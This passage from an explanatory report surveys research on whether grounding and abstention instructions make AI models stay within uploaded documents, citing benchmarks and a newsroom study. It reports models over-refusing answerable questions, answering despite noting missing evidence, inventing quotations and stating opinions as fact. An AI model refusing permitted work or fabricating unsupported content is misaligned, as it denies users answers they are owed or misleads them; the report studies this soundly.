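Each defect came in three strengths. The mildest left the question answerable, but with the other two the model was supposed to decline to answer. The prompt combined a grounding instruction with a long abstention instruction that listed a code for each defect, gave definitions and examples, and specified which code to use if several applied. Few ordinary users would write a prompt this thorough.

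Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy on questions with a single passage, at 73.0%. When each question came with ten passages, it fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%. A refusal counts as accurate only if the model gives the right reason, so these scores don't measure how often models declined when they should have. With one passage, GPT-4o declined 95.7% of the questions it should have declined, but gave the right reason in only 54.1% of those cases. Models often reported that information was missing when the problem was something else.

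That scoring is too harsh for someone who only wants to avoid made-up answers, but the reason for declining can still matter. If the tenant's lease and its appendix give different notice periods, and the model tells her the documents don't state one, she avoids a wrong answer but misses the conflict. She might then rely on whatever notice is usual in her area.

More encouragingly, models given a single passage correctly reported missing information in 76–98% of cases, depending on the model. This result is the most relevant to "say so if the answer is not there." It fits Setiawan's finding that models mostly abstain when the evidence is absent, and extends it to larger models. But even the best model identified mismatched detail only 31.1% of the time. Users therefore have less reason to expect a warning when they ask for an average that the files can't support than when they ask about something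 the files never mention.

The drop with ten passages came partly from models answering questions they should have declined, not only from choosing the wrong code. Amazon's Nova Premier answered 53.7% of such questions in that set. More text probably makes defects harder to spot, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, since the two sets also used different questions and scoring methods. An expert who checked samples of the altered questions passed 93.1% of those with one passage and 88.3% of those with ten, so some apparent errors may come from faulty questions.

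### The price of caution

Models that answered fewer of the questions they should have declined tended to decline more of the questions they should have answered. Muhamed and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the two error rates across models (−0.78 with one passage). GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but declined 62.8% of those it should have answered. OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly answered 21.5% and wrongly declined 17.8%. The Claude models were in between, wrongly answering about 11% and wrongly declining 32–42%.

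The researchers gave the "answerable" questions in this test mild defects to induce models to decline, and the prompt had far more words on reasons to refuse than on how to answer. GPT-4o's 62.8% therefore doesn't mean that it declines most ordinary questions about documents. Over-abstention is usually much lower with unaltered questions. Itai and colleagues measured it at 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.3% for GPT-4.1, averaged over Japanese and English, although Claude Sonnet 4 declined far more often.

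Claude's caution had some benefit in that test. When passages contradicted each other, Claude Sonnet 4 noticed and abstained every time, while many other models relied on one source without checking it against the others. But caution doesn't always reflect good judgment. Itai and colleagues also found that small models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to abstain too often, probably because they couldn't work out the answer even when it was in the passages.

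Results from a single prompt can't show whether an instruction moves a model along this trade-off or improves both rates. GRAB-RAG suggests that small models move along the trade-off, since they gave fewer unsupported answers but abstained needlessly more often. For larger models, the best evidence comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions.

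Most of these questions aren't about supplied documents. One asks how much of a medicine to give a dog when the prescribed dose is 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Others concern unsolved problems, matters of taste or recent events. Three of the datasets are closer to what a user would ask about their own files. QASPER contains questions about research papers, and SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue contain questions about supplied passages. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, to include asking for clarification, pointing out a false assumption or giving an answer with suitable caveats.

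With no special instruction, GPT-4o abstained on 69% of the questions where it should have, averaged across the datasets. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so differences of two or three points mean little.

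Kirichenko and colleagues then added a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's question. In it, they told the model to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when there wasn't enough evidence, to question false assumptions, and to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. The prompt made both ordinary models and models trained to reason at length abstain more often, without significantly lowering precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted.

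High precision doesn't show that the instruction avoided the trade-off. Precision is a poor guide to how often a model declines good questions, because it depends heavily on how many of the questions are unanswerable. In the invented example of the tenant and her neighbours, 80 questions were answerable and 20 weren't, and 14 of the model's 22 abstentions were warranted, a precision of 64%. If 20 were answerable and 80 weren't, the same error rates would give 56 warranted abstentions and 2 needless ones, a precision of 97%. A test with many unanswerable questions can therefore make over-abstention look rarer than it would be for someone whose documents contain most of the answers.

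Kirichenko and colleagues have a different reservation. They consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it gives models the ability to reason about uncertainty, which they think models lack. This matters to users if the model abstains only on the kinds of problem that the prompt describes. The prompt named several of the categories that the benchmark tests, such as questions with false assumptions, but a user writing a prompt for a lease or a set of medical notes can't know in advance which kinds of problem to describe.

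### Does more reasoning help?

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models that reason before answering were less likely to abstain when they should than the ordinary models they were built from. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 46% of the questions where it should have, against 66% for the original. The other reasoning model, s1.1, abstained on 43%, against 71% for Qwen2.5 32B, from which it was built. The average drop was 24 percentage points, or about a third of the original rate. The paper's summary gives this drop as 24%.

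The models' reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, but they still gave definite answers and sometimes made up the missing information. With more room to reason about mathematical problems, s1.1 solved more of the answerable ones, but its abstention on the unanswerable ones stayed the same or got worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training which rewards correct final answers teaches models to answer even when a question has no answer.

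The drop doesn't occur in every reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 averaged 66% in the same benchmark, close to GPT-4o's 69%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best refusal accuracy with ten passages in Muhamed and colleagues' test. Asking an existing model to think for longer also differs from training it to reason. When Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) of extra reasoning, its refusal accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. This result and Setiawan's suggest that adding "think carefully about whether the answer is there" to a prompt is unlikely to help or hurt much.

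### What newer models do

All of these benchmarks used models from 2025 or earlier, and tests of newer models differ from them in important ways. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. Each question offered four answers and the option "I abstain from answering". One version of each question included the correct answer. In the other, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one, so the model should have abstained.

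When the correct answer was removed, abstentions rose by only 5.05 percentage points on average, much less than would be expected if the models had used the option selectively. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and Astra (11.1 points). How often models abstained depended far more on the model than on whether the correct answer was available. When it was available, Astra abstained 63.0% of the time, the three Claude models 36.1–48.5%, and two other OpenAI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra, almost never. Sol and Terra still picked an answer at least 89% of the time when every answer was wrong.

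This is limited evidence about document use because the models had no research papers in front of them. A model that didn't know the answer therefore had good reason to abstain in both versions. Wilcox and colleagues count such an abstention as an error if the correct answer was among the options, but Astra, which abstained most, also had the highest overall score. A model with the relevant paper in its context could check each option against it. The variation between models does carry over to document use. A person who switches from Terra to Astra could find that the same invitation to abstain, which had almost no effect on Terra, makes Astra abstain on most questions.

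*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) offers a closer parallel to working with files. The researchers gave AI agents, which can write and run their own code, questions about biological datasets. They then removed the data needed for the answer, or changed it so that a different answer was correct. The Claude agents got 95% of the 18 main questions right with the original data, but also got 83% right with no data. Agents often noticed that the evidence was missing and still gave the same answer. One agent was asked which gene identifies a type of cell that lines blood vessels, after the researchers had deleted that gene from the data. It reported that the gene wasn't in the dataset but still chose it as "the only option left".

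This shows that a model can recognize that evidence is missing without that affecting its answer, much as the reasoning models in AbstentionBench expressed doubt and then answered. It doesn't show that the agents would ignore an instruction to abstain, because the standard version of the task didn't invite them to. Zhang and Li found that adding an option to abstain helped but wasn't enough on its own. The multiple-choice format probably made the problem worse, because an agent could rule out the other answers, which a model can't do when someone asks an open question about a contract.

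Abstention can also depend on what came earlier in the conversation. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested four openly available models on evidence that neither supported nor contradicted a claim. When the assistant had confidently stated the claim in an earlier reply, Gemma abstained 31.9 percentage points less often than it did with no hint. When the user insisted on the claim, gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often. The user was asking for confirmation, and replies that the model couldn't confirm the claim counted as abstentions, which may explain some of that increase. Nemotron almost never abstained, whatever came before.

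The effect on Gemma is a concern for anyone who asks several questions in one chat. If the model has already answered that pets need the landlord's consent, and the tenant asks it to check the lease again, its earlier answer may make it less likely to respond that the lease doesn't mention pets.

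## How much do the wording and placement of the instruction matter?

Most people never compare different wordings of their rule. This may do little harm for a grounding instruction, since Canedo's reworded template suppressed answers from outside the documents about as well as the original. Abstention instructions are more sensitive to wording, and a version that produces more abstentions isn't necessarily better.

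### More abstentions or better ones

Suppose the tenant and her neighbours try two new wordings on their 100 questions, 80 of which their leases answer. These invented results show what could happen:

| Wording | Abstains when the lease has no answer (of 20) | Abstains when the lease has the answer (of 80) | Gap between the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 (70%) | 8 (10%) | 60 points |
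| New wording A | 18 (90%) | 24 (30%) | 60 points |
| New wording B | 18 (90%) | 8 (10%) | 80 points |

Both new wordings prevent four unsupported answers. Wording A makes the model more cautious about every question, so tenants also lose 16 answers that are in their leases. They lose none with Wording B, because the model has become better at telling which questions the lease answers.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of gap to measure how well a model chooses when to abstain. The gap is 100 points for a model that chooses perfectly and zero for one that abstains at random. It is also zero for a model that never abstains, even if that model could tell the questions apart. An instruction can therefore widen the gap just by letting the model act on a difference it could already detect.

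### Threats and lists of reasons

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) compared a standard prompt, which didn't mention abstaining, with one that warned that mistakes would have terrible consequences and that the user would be fined and imprisoned for them. The second prompt also told the model to answer only if it was "super confident" and otherwise to say that it didn't know. Most of the questions were about long documents, which the models read as images of pages. The documents contained the answers to 837 of these questions. The researchers made another 689 unanswerable, for instance by hiding a page or adding a caption that contradicted it.

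Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, compared a short instruction with a detailed one. The model used video frames to answer questions about the inside of a home. Half of the questions couldn't be answered from the footage, such as one about what is inside a closed box. The short instruction warned that a question might require abstention and told the model to decide first whether to abstain. The detailed instruction forbade guessing and listed five reasons to abstain, each with a definition, typical trigger phrases and a rule for deciding.

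Over-abstention rates can be calculated from the other rates in each paper, though neither paper gives them directly. The last three rows of the table are from Wu and colleagues, and the rest are from Madhusudhan and colleagues' document questions.

| Model | Abstention instruction | Missed abstention | Over-abstention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 83.0% | 1.7% | 15.3 |
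| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Threat | 28.8% | 9.4% | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | None | 98.0% | 0.5% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | Threat | 46.5% | 6.8% | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | None | 96.4% | 1.0% | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Threat | 62.1% | 6.9% | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | None | 71.4% | 8.6% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Short | 24.1% | 57.6% | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Detailed | 38.1% | 41.2% | 20.7 |

The threat prompt prevented many unsupported answers while losing relatively few correct ones. GPT-5 declined to answer about six percentage points more of the answerable questions, but the share it answered correctly fell by only 1.7 points, from 62.9% to 61.2%, so most of the additional answers it withheld would probably have been wrong.

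The improvement may not have come from the threat itself, however. Unlike the standard prompt, the prompt with the threat also gave the model permission to say that it didn't know, and a polite sentence giving that permission might have worked as well. GPT-5 could express doubt without a threat. When Madhusudhan and colleagues used the standard prompt but asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5, GPT-5 gave a rating of 3 or lower, or abstained, on 58.6% of the unanswerable document questions. With the threat and no rating, it abstained on 53.5%.

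The threat prompt also worked much better when evidence was missing than when it was contradictory. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received it along with a request to reason step by step, it abstained on 86.4% of the questions whose evidence the researchers had removed, but on only 37.6% of those where they had added a contradiction. Such a warning would therefore help much less with conflicting versions of a contract than with missing clauses.

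Under a third prompt, Claude had to work out what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer. It abstained on 82.8% of the unanswerable document questions, more than with the threat. But it correctly answered only 46.4% of the answerable ones, compared with 64.6% with the threat. On a separate set of science questions about images, this prompt did better than the threat on both measures. So testing a wording on one kind of material is a poor guide to how it will do on another.

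Wu and colleagues' two instructions, a short prompt and a detailed list, mainly made the 7B model more cautious. Both greatly reduced missed abstention but raised over-abstention by about as much. The detailed list did slightly better than the short prompt in this test, but much worse in a second test, with an agent that explores a simulated home before answering. The agent's over-abstention rose from 21% with no instruction to 65% with the short prompt and practically 100% with the detailed list, which left it answering almost no questions.

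The models probably explain more of the difference between the two studies than the wording does. Madhusudhan and colleagues' models almost never abstained at first, so they had unused ability, and the two strongest gained most. The 7B model seems to have had little unused ability, like the small models in Setiawan's tests.

### Examples in the prompt

People sometimes add an example to show a model what they want. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, tried this with Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model. Each question came with a long text and asked who held a post or was married to someone at a given time. All four prompts told the model to write "No Answer" if there was no correct answer. One had no example, one had an answerable question with its answer, one had an unanswerable question marked "No Answer", and one had both examples.

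The unanswerable example made the model abstain more often, whether or not abstaining was correct. With both examples, the model behaved much as it did with only the answerable one. Users who include an unanswerable example should therefore probably pair it with an answerable one. This evidence is weak, though, because the researchers used the same two examples throughout and reported the comparison for only one model.

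### Putting a price on mistakes

Zong and colleagues told models what each outcome was worth. The models answered questions from memory, often about obscure facts, so the results bear on how models respond to wording, not on how well they read documents. After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain had very different effects across models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of the answers it would have got wrong, but also 53% of those it would have got right.

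The researchers' own prompt awarded 1 point for a correct answer, deducted 1 for a wrong one and awarded 0.4 for abstaining, so answering was worthwhile only above 70% confidence. It also asked for a confidence score and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers but only 19% of its right ones, so the gap widened from 34 to 44 points. Llama's gap rose from almost nothing to 49 points.

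Each part of the prompt contributed to the gap. Without the reward and penalty points, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions instead of 56%, and the gap shrank to 33 points. Without the confidence score, it answered only 25%, and the gap shrank to 30. Asking for a score therefore seems to have kept the model from abstaining indiscriminately. Raising the reward for abstaining had far more effect than raising the penalty for a wrong answer. A user who writes "a wrong answer would be a disaster" might do better to write that "not in the documents" is a useful answer, although Zong and colleagues tested points rather than that wording.

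Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, also found that the size of the penalty hardly mattered. They removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and allowed the model to abstain. On questions that GPT-5 mini had reliably answered when the correct option was there, it chose a wrong option 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the time when the penalty was 0.5, 1 and 2 points respectively.

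Changing the abstention instruction had a larger effect. The table shows how often three of the models chose a wrong option on questions they had reliably answered before, with the penalty fixed at 1 point.

| Model | Scoring rule only | "If you are unsure" | "If none of the given choices is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
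| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |

Naming the exact condition reduced wrong choices for all six models in this comparison but didn't eliminate them. In one case, GPT-5 mini correctly calculated an answer of about 1.582, saw that it wasn't listed and chose 1.618 as the closest. Every question lacked the correct option, so Kim and Jung's results don't show whether the more exact wording would also make models abstain more often when the correct option is listed.

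The exact condition, "if the lease does not say," also suits work from documents better because it rules out answers from the model's own knowledge, which "if you are unsure" allows when the model is confident.

### Where to put the rule

Many chat tools let users save standing instructions, which usually go into the system prompt, or type the rule into the same message as the question. Madhusudhan and colleagues put their instructions in the system prompt, as did Kim and Jung, and neither study compared this with other positions. The document results show that a rule in the system prompt can have a large effect when the question and the document pages come after it, but they don't show whether the same words would work better next to the question. Someone who pastes in a long contract can put the rule both before and after it, which adds one sentence.

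### Whether the rule lasts

A model may follow a rule less reliably as the conversation continues. In *StateWise* (2026), users set rules that a program could check, and a model with no special training followed 88.7% of them in the first turn and 65.3% in the eighth. In a *DIAL* (2026) test with ten unrelated requests in one conversation, only the first message included an instruction to bring a certain concept into the answers. By the tenth reply, the instruction had almost no measurable effect.

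Simple rules can last longer. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 1.5B with a system prompt to answer only in French while the user wrote in English. The model answered in French for all eight turns in 78% of 32 conversations. When the researchers increased the model's attention to the system prompt, this share rose to between 84% and 91%, but the sample was too small for the increase to be statistically significant.

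*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tested whether newer models still held to something established earlier in longer conversations, using 40 scenarios for the longest ones. Between turns 12 and 50, the rate fell from 100% to 95% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, from 96% to 82.5% for GPT-5.4, and from 54% to 32.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the length of the conversation. In most of the later failures, it seems the model could still recall what it was supposed to hold to. If so, asking a model to repeat its instructions is a poor check on whether it is following them.

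None of these four studies tested a grounding rule, and the results for one may well be different. When a model switches from French to English, the user notices at once and can remind it. But an answer about notice periods looks the same whether it comes from the lease or from the model's training, so a tenant might not notice that the model had stopped following the rule.

Other tests measure grounding directly, in conversations about documents. In *MTRAG* (2025), models had particular trouble with unanswerable questions and with later turns. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a competition built on that test, in which the last answer of a conversation has to be grounded strictly in the supplied documents. These tests can't show that models follow the grounding instruction less as a conversation goes on, because later questions often depend on earlier ones and may be harder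 for that reason.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compares how systems answer the same 750 questions when each is asked all at once and when it is spread over several turns. Systems did worse when the question was spread out, partly because they lost some of its meaning when rephrasing it and partly because they lost evidence between turns. Both can happen without the model forgetting any rule.

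Repeating the rule with each important question is a sensible precaution. Starting a new chat may be better still, because it also removes the model's earlier answers. In the test of search agents, earlier answers made Gemma less likely to abstain.

### When other requests get in the way

Users often combine the rule with a request about length or style, which can weaken it. Kim and Jung ran their test once asking the models to reason before answering and once telling them to give only the answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite abstained on 83.8% of the questions when asked to reason and 18.4% when told to give only the answer. GPT-4.1 mini's rate fell from 69.0% to 41.6%, while GPT-5 mini's barely changed, from 85.6% to 84.5%.

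The short format probably kept the weaker models from working out that none of the options was right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on the original questions, which included the correct option, also fell from 96.5% to 55.4%. The effect may be smaller for looking up a deposit, which takes much less work than solving a mathematics problem. It could be larger if the tenant asks for the total cost of moving in, which the model has to add up from several clauses.

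A short format can also leave no room for abstention. If the tenant asks whether she can keep a cat and asks for only "yes" or "no", a model can't tell her that the lease doesn't mention pets without disobeying her. She can avoid this by offering a third option, "not stated", much as Kim and Jung's prompt listed "ABSTAIN" as a permitted reply.

A request to be thorough can conflict with an instruction to use only the document. If the tenant asks for a complete guide to ending her lease, and the lease has only two sentences on the subject, a model can make the guide look complete only by adding material from elsewhere. She could tell it that a short guide is fine if the lease contains little, which makes clear that staying within the lease matters more than completeness.

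## How often do document tools stray from their documents in realistic use?

Most of the tests described so far asked for a name, a number or a choice between listed options. People who upload files often want something longer, such as a summary or a comparison, and each extra sentence gives the model another chance to add something the files don't support. Many also use finished products, such as NotebookLM, which have their own safeguards.

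### Long answers under a strict instruction

Jacovi and colleagues built FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that tests long answers. Outside annotators wrote its 1,719 prompts, each combining a document from the web, a request and an instruction to rely on the document alone. In one example, the document covers court rulings on federal marijuana prosecutions, the request is "What did the first circuit conclude?", and the instruction rules out external sources and prior knowledge. The documents average 2,500 tokens, or roughly four pages, and the longest have 32,000.

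Language models then judge each response and pass it only if it meets the request and the document supports every claim. The second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), keeps the prompts but uses newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. A model's score is the share of its responses that pass, averaged over the two judges. The table gives scores for nine of the fifteen models, along with their results on a separate test of facts recalled from memory.

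| Model | Long answers that passed | Questions answered correctly from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 20.5% |

Even the best model failed on about a quarter of the prompts, but most of its individual claims were probably grounded. If every response contained 20 claims, each with the same independent chance of being grounded, a pass rate of 74.2% would mean that about 98.5% of claims were grounded, and a pass rate of 50% would mean that about 96.6% were. Someone who forwards a whole summary to a client is therefore much more likely to pass on an ungrounded claim than someone who uses a single fact from it.

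Newer models didn't always score higher on grounding. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 5.2 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it recalled far more facts. Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), highlighted Gemini 3 Pro's gains in memory and web search but didn't discuss the drop in grounding. A person who upgrades to a more knowledgeable model may not get one that keeps more closely to their files.

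### How much the scores depend on the test

The judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 other responses, of which the raters considered 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded. The accuracy, precision and recall that they report for each judge imply these counts:

| Judge | Grounded responses it passed (of 252) | Ungrounded responses it passed (of 68) | Share of all responses it passed |
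|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 35 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 22 | 64% |

Of the two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of the ungrounded responses, and GPT-5 rejected more than a quarter of the grounded ones. On average they passed 70% of the responses, while the human raters passed 79%. The scores in the first table may therefore be several points too low, though the error could differ from model to model.

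Changing the judges can also change a score considerably. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8% on the first version of the benchmark, according to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a web page that collects benchmark results. With the same prompts and the new judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%. The new judges probably account for most of the gap, though the preview may have differed a little from the later model. Jacovi and colleagues also found that judges scored their own responses about 3% higher than those of other models. The second version no longer has a judge from Anthropic, which could put the Claude models at a slight disadvantage if judges also favour their developer's other models.

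Other tests give much lower error rates for the same models. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced FaithJudge, which shows a judge model examples of errors that people have labelled. It covers summaries, answers to questions and text written from data. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates of 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.9% for GPT-4.1. The same two models failed 25.8% and 54.4% of the time on FACTS Grounding. FACTS also fails responses that don't meet the request, which explains some of the difference, but in the first version this lowered scores by only 1–5%. Most of the difference is probably because the two tests use different tasks and judges.

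For models released in 2026, the closest figures come from a different test, Vectara's leaderboard, on which models summarise articles that the company keeps private. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), a second-hand copy of the May results, lists hallucination rates of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the description published with that model in May, reports no FACTS score. The two tests differ too much to show whether models have improved since the FACTS results, and the Vectara figures don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. But they do suggest that unsupported claims were still fairly common in the spring.

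### What FACTS Grounding doesn't test

Every prompt in FACTS Grounding includes the grounding instruction, so the scores measure how often models comply with it, not how much difference it makes. GPT-5 passed 69.6% of the time with the instruction. The instruction's effect would be about 5 percentage points if GPT-5 passed 65% of the time without it, but about 40 points if it passed 30% of the time. The improvement that Zahraei and colleagues measured can't be used to estimate this effect, because it comes from one-sentence summaries of documents that contradicted what the models had learned.

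The benchmark also tests only half of the tenant's rule. The annotators wrote requests that the document could answer, so a model never needs to say that the answer isn't there. They avoided requests that call for mathematics, logical reasoning or expert knowledge, which excludes questions like the tenant's about the total cost of moving in.

Some prompts include the competing demands real users make. One asks which famous economists a document mentions and requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points each. If the document only mentions an economist in passing, a model may have to choose between inventing material and breaking the format. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

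### Three products and 300 documents

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on the kind of material a reporter might collect. They gathered 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. In July and August 2025, they ran five queries on the tools, using sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents.

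The five queries ranged from a broad request for the dominant arguments for a ban to a specific request for the arguments in one Supreme Court case, point by point, with testimony, data and page numbers. None included an instruction to use only the documents, so the study shows what these products do when the user doesn't give one.

One of the researchers then read the 40 responses sentence by sentence and marked the hallucinations. Twelve responses (30%) contained at least one.

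| Tool | How the documents reached the model | Responses with an error | Average errors in those responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | Retrieval | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | All documents in the prompt | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | Retrieval, with citations | 2 of 15 (13%) | 3 |

The paper gives inconsistent counts of faulty responses for ChatGPT and Gemini, though the rate is 40% for both either way. The table follows the methods section, with 4 of 10 for ChatGPT and 6 of 15 for Gemini. ChatGPT had fewer queries because it accepted only 100 documents and so missed the five queries on the full set. The results section swaps the two counts, but the paper's other figures fit the version in the table. Multiplying the faulty responses by the average errors in each gives 6 + 24 + 6 = 36 errors, and the five that the researchers call "alarming" would be 14% of them,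 as the paper reports. With the counts swapped, the total would be 31 and the share 16%.

NotebookLM's advantage is uncertain. It gave 2 faulty responses out of 15, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 40%. The other two tools combined gave 10 out of 25. Fisher's exact test on this comparison gives a p-value of about 0.15, so a difference at least this large could easily arise by chance. The responses also aren't independent, because each tool received the same five queries with different numbers of documents.

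A single query, for a comparison of a Supreme Court ruling and a Washington Post article about the case, accounts for much of the difference. ChatGPT and Gemini both made errors on it with every set of documents, and these were five of their ten faulty responses. On the other four queries, they made errors in 5 of 20 responses (25%). With a different set of five queries, the tools' measured error rates might have been much closer.

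Hagar and colleagues acknowledge that their sample can't establish precise error rates and that other topics may give different results. The study also has the weakness of using only one annotator, since many of the errors were matters of interpretation and a second reader might have disagreed. It is more useful for identifying kinds of error than for estimating how often they occur.

### Opinions that turn into facts

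Most of the errors weren't invented names or numbers. One common error was describing a document in ways its text didn't support, such as by saying that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a court filing was for legal practitioners. These descriptions matter because a reporter might use them to decide how much weight to give a source.

Another common error was reporting someone's opinion as fact. For example, a senator gave a view of TikTok's dangers at a hearing, and the tool simply stated that TikTok was dangerous. Sometimes the tool hedged with phrases like "is seen as" but didn't say who saw it that way.

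Dropping an attribution is an error under Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test, even when the words come from the documents. If a transcript records a senator calling TikTok dangerous, most people wouldn't accept the sentence "According to the transcript, TikTok is dangerous," because the transcript supports only a claim about what the senator said. Dropping the attribution makes the claim look stronger than it does in the source. The hedges that Zahraei and colleagues marked as unfaithful have the opposite effect, because they add an attribution that makes a claim look weaker.

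The tenant could easily run into this problem. Suppose she uploads her lease and a letter in which the landlord says she owes $300 for a stained carpet. If she asks what she owes, a model might answer "$300 for carpet damage", presenting the landlord's claim as an established debt. Telling the model to use only the documents wouldn't obviously prevent this, because the answer does come from her documents. Adding "say who makes each claim" might work better, although Hagar and colleagues didn't test that wording.

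Some errors were more serious. In one response, ChatGPT described a possible ban as American lawmakers' answer to Chinese policy, which the cited document didn't mention. Several errors involved made-up quotations. Hagar and colleagues advise journalists that facts and names are likely to be accurate and that interpretation and attribution need the closest checking. But reporters should check every quotation too.

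### What Google promises

NotebookLM, which did best in the newsroom study, has changed since then, so its 13% error rate applies to an older version. In June 2026, *Do better research with NotebookLM* (Wuellner and Bin Shafqat, 2026) introduced features that let it carry out tasks for the user. In July, Google renamed it Gemini Notebook but kept it as a separate product (Google, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, 2026).

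Google's help page *Use chat in Gemini Notebook* says that chat responses "only use data from your sources". It also describes experimental features that can search the web and that work "with or without sources". The first statement may apply only to ordinary questions, but the page doesn't explain how it fits with these features.

The rule can also change with the app. According to Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps*, a user can open the same notebook in the general Gemini app, where chats can include web searches. Suppose the tenant keeps her lease in a notebook and asks about notice periods in both apps. Google tells her that one answer comes only from her lease, while the answer in the Gemini app may also draw on a website about local law. That could be useful, but she needs to know whether an answer may include outside sources.

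Organisations sometimes repeat the simpler version of the promise to their users. Bowdoin College's guide *What is Gemini Notebook?* describes the responses as grounded "exclusively in the sources you upload". A student who reads that has little reason to expect a web search or to look for the kinds of error that Hagar and colleagues found.

Google warns that Gemini Notebook can make mistakes. *Learn about Gemini Notebook* also lists three reasons the tool may fail to answer a question: the information may not be in the sources, the question may be too vague for the tool to find the right passage, or the source may contain language that triggers a safety filter, which can happen even with historical material. So if the tool can't answer a historian's question about a massacre, the answer may still be in the files.

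### What a product adds to a sentence in a prompt

Unlike a user's one-sentence instruction, a finished product can retrieve relevant passages and require a citation for each claim. The provider can also send its own instructions with every question, and it can test many wordings on many documents, which few users would do.

Some systems check the model's answer separately after it is written. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes one such check for developers. The developer's software sends the answer and a list of facts to Google's service, which compares them, and the developer can set a threshold for citations. This kind of check doesn't depend on the model following an instruction in its prompt, but the checker can make mistakes, as the FACTS judges do.

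Each of these parts could help or do harm. Retrieval keeps irrelevant text away from the model, but it might pass on a senator's words without the line that names the speaker. A citation requirement might stop the model from making claims it can't find a passage for, or it might lead the model to attach a loosely related passage to a claim it would have made anyway. In the second case, the answer would contain just as many errors, and the user would have to open the citations to find them. Citations can also be imprecise. According to Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*, the tool cites the whole document when a source is very short.

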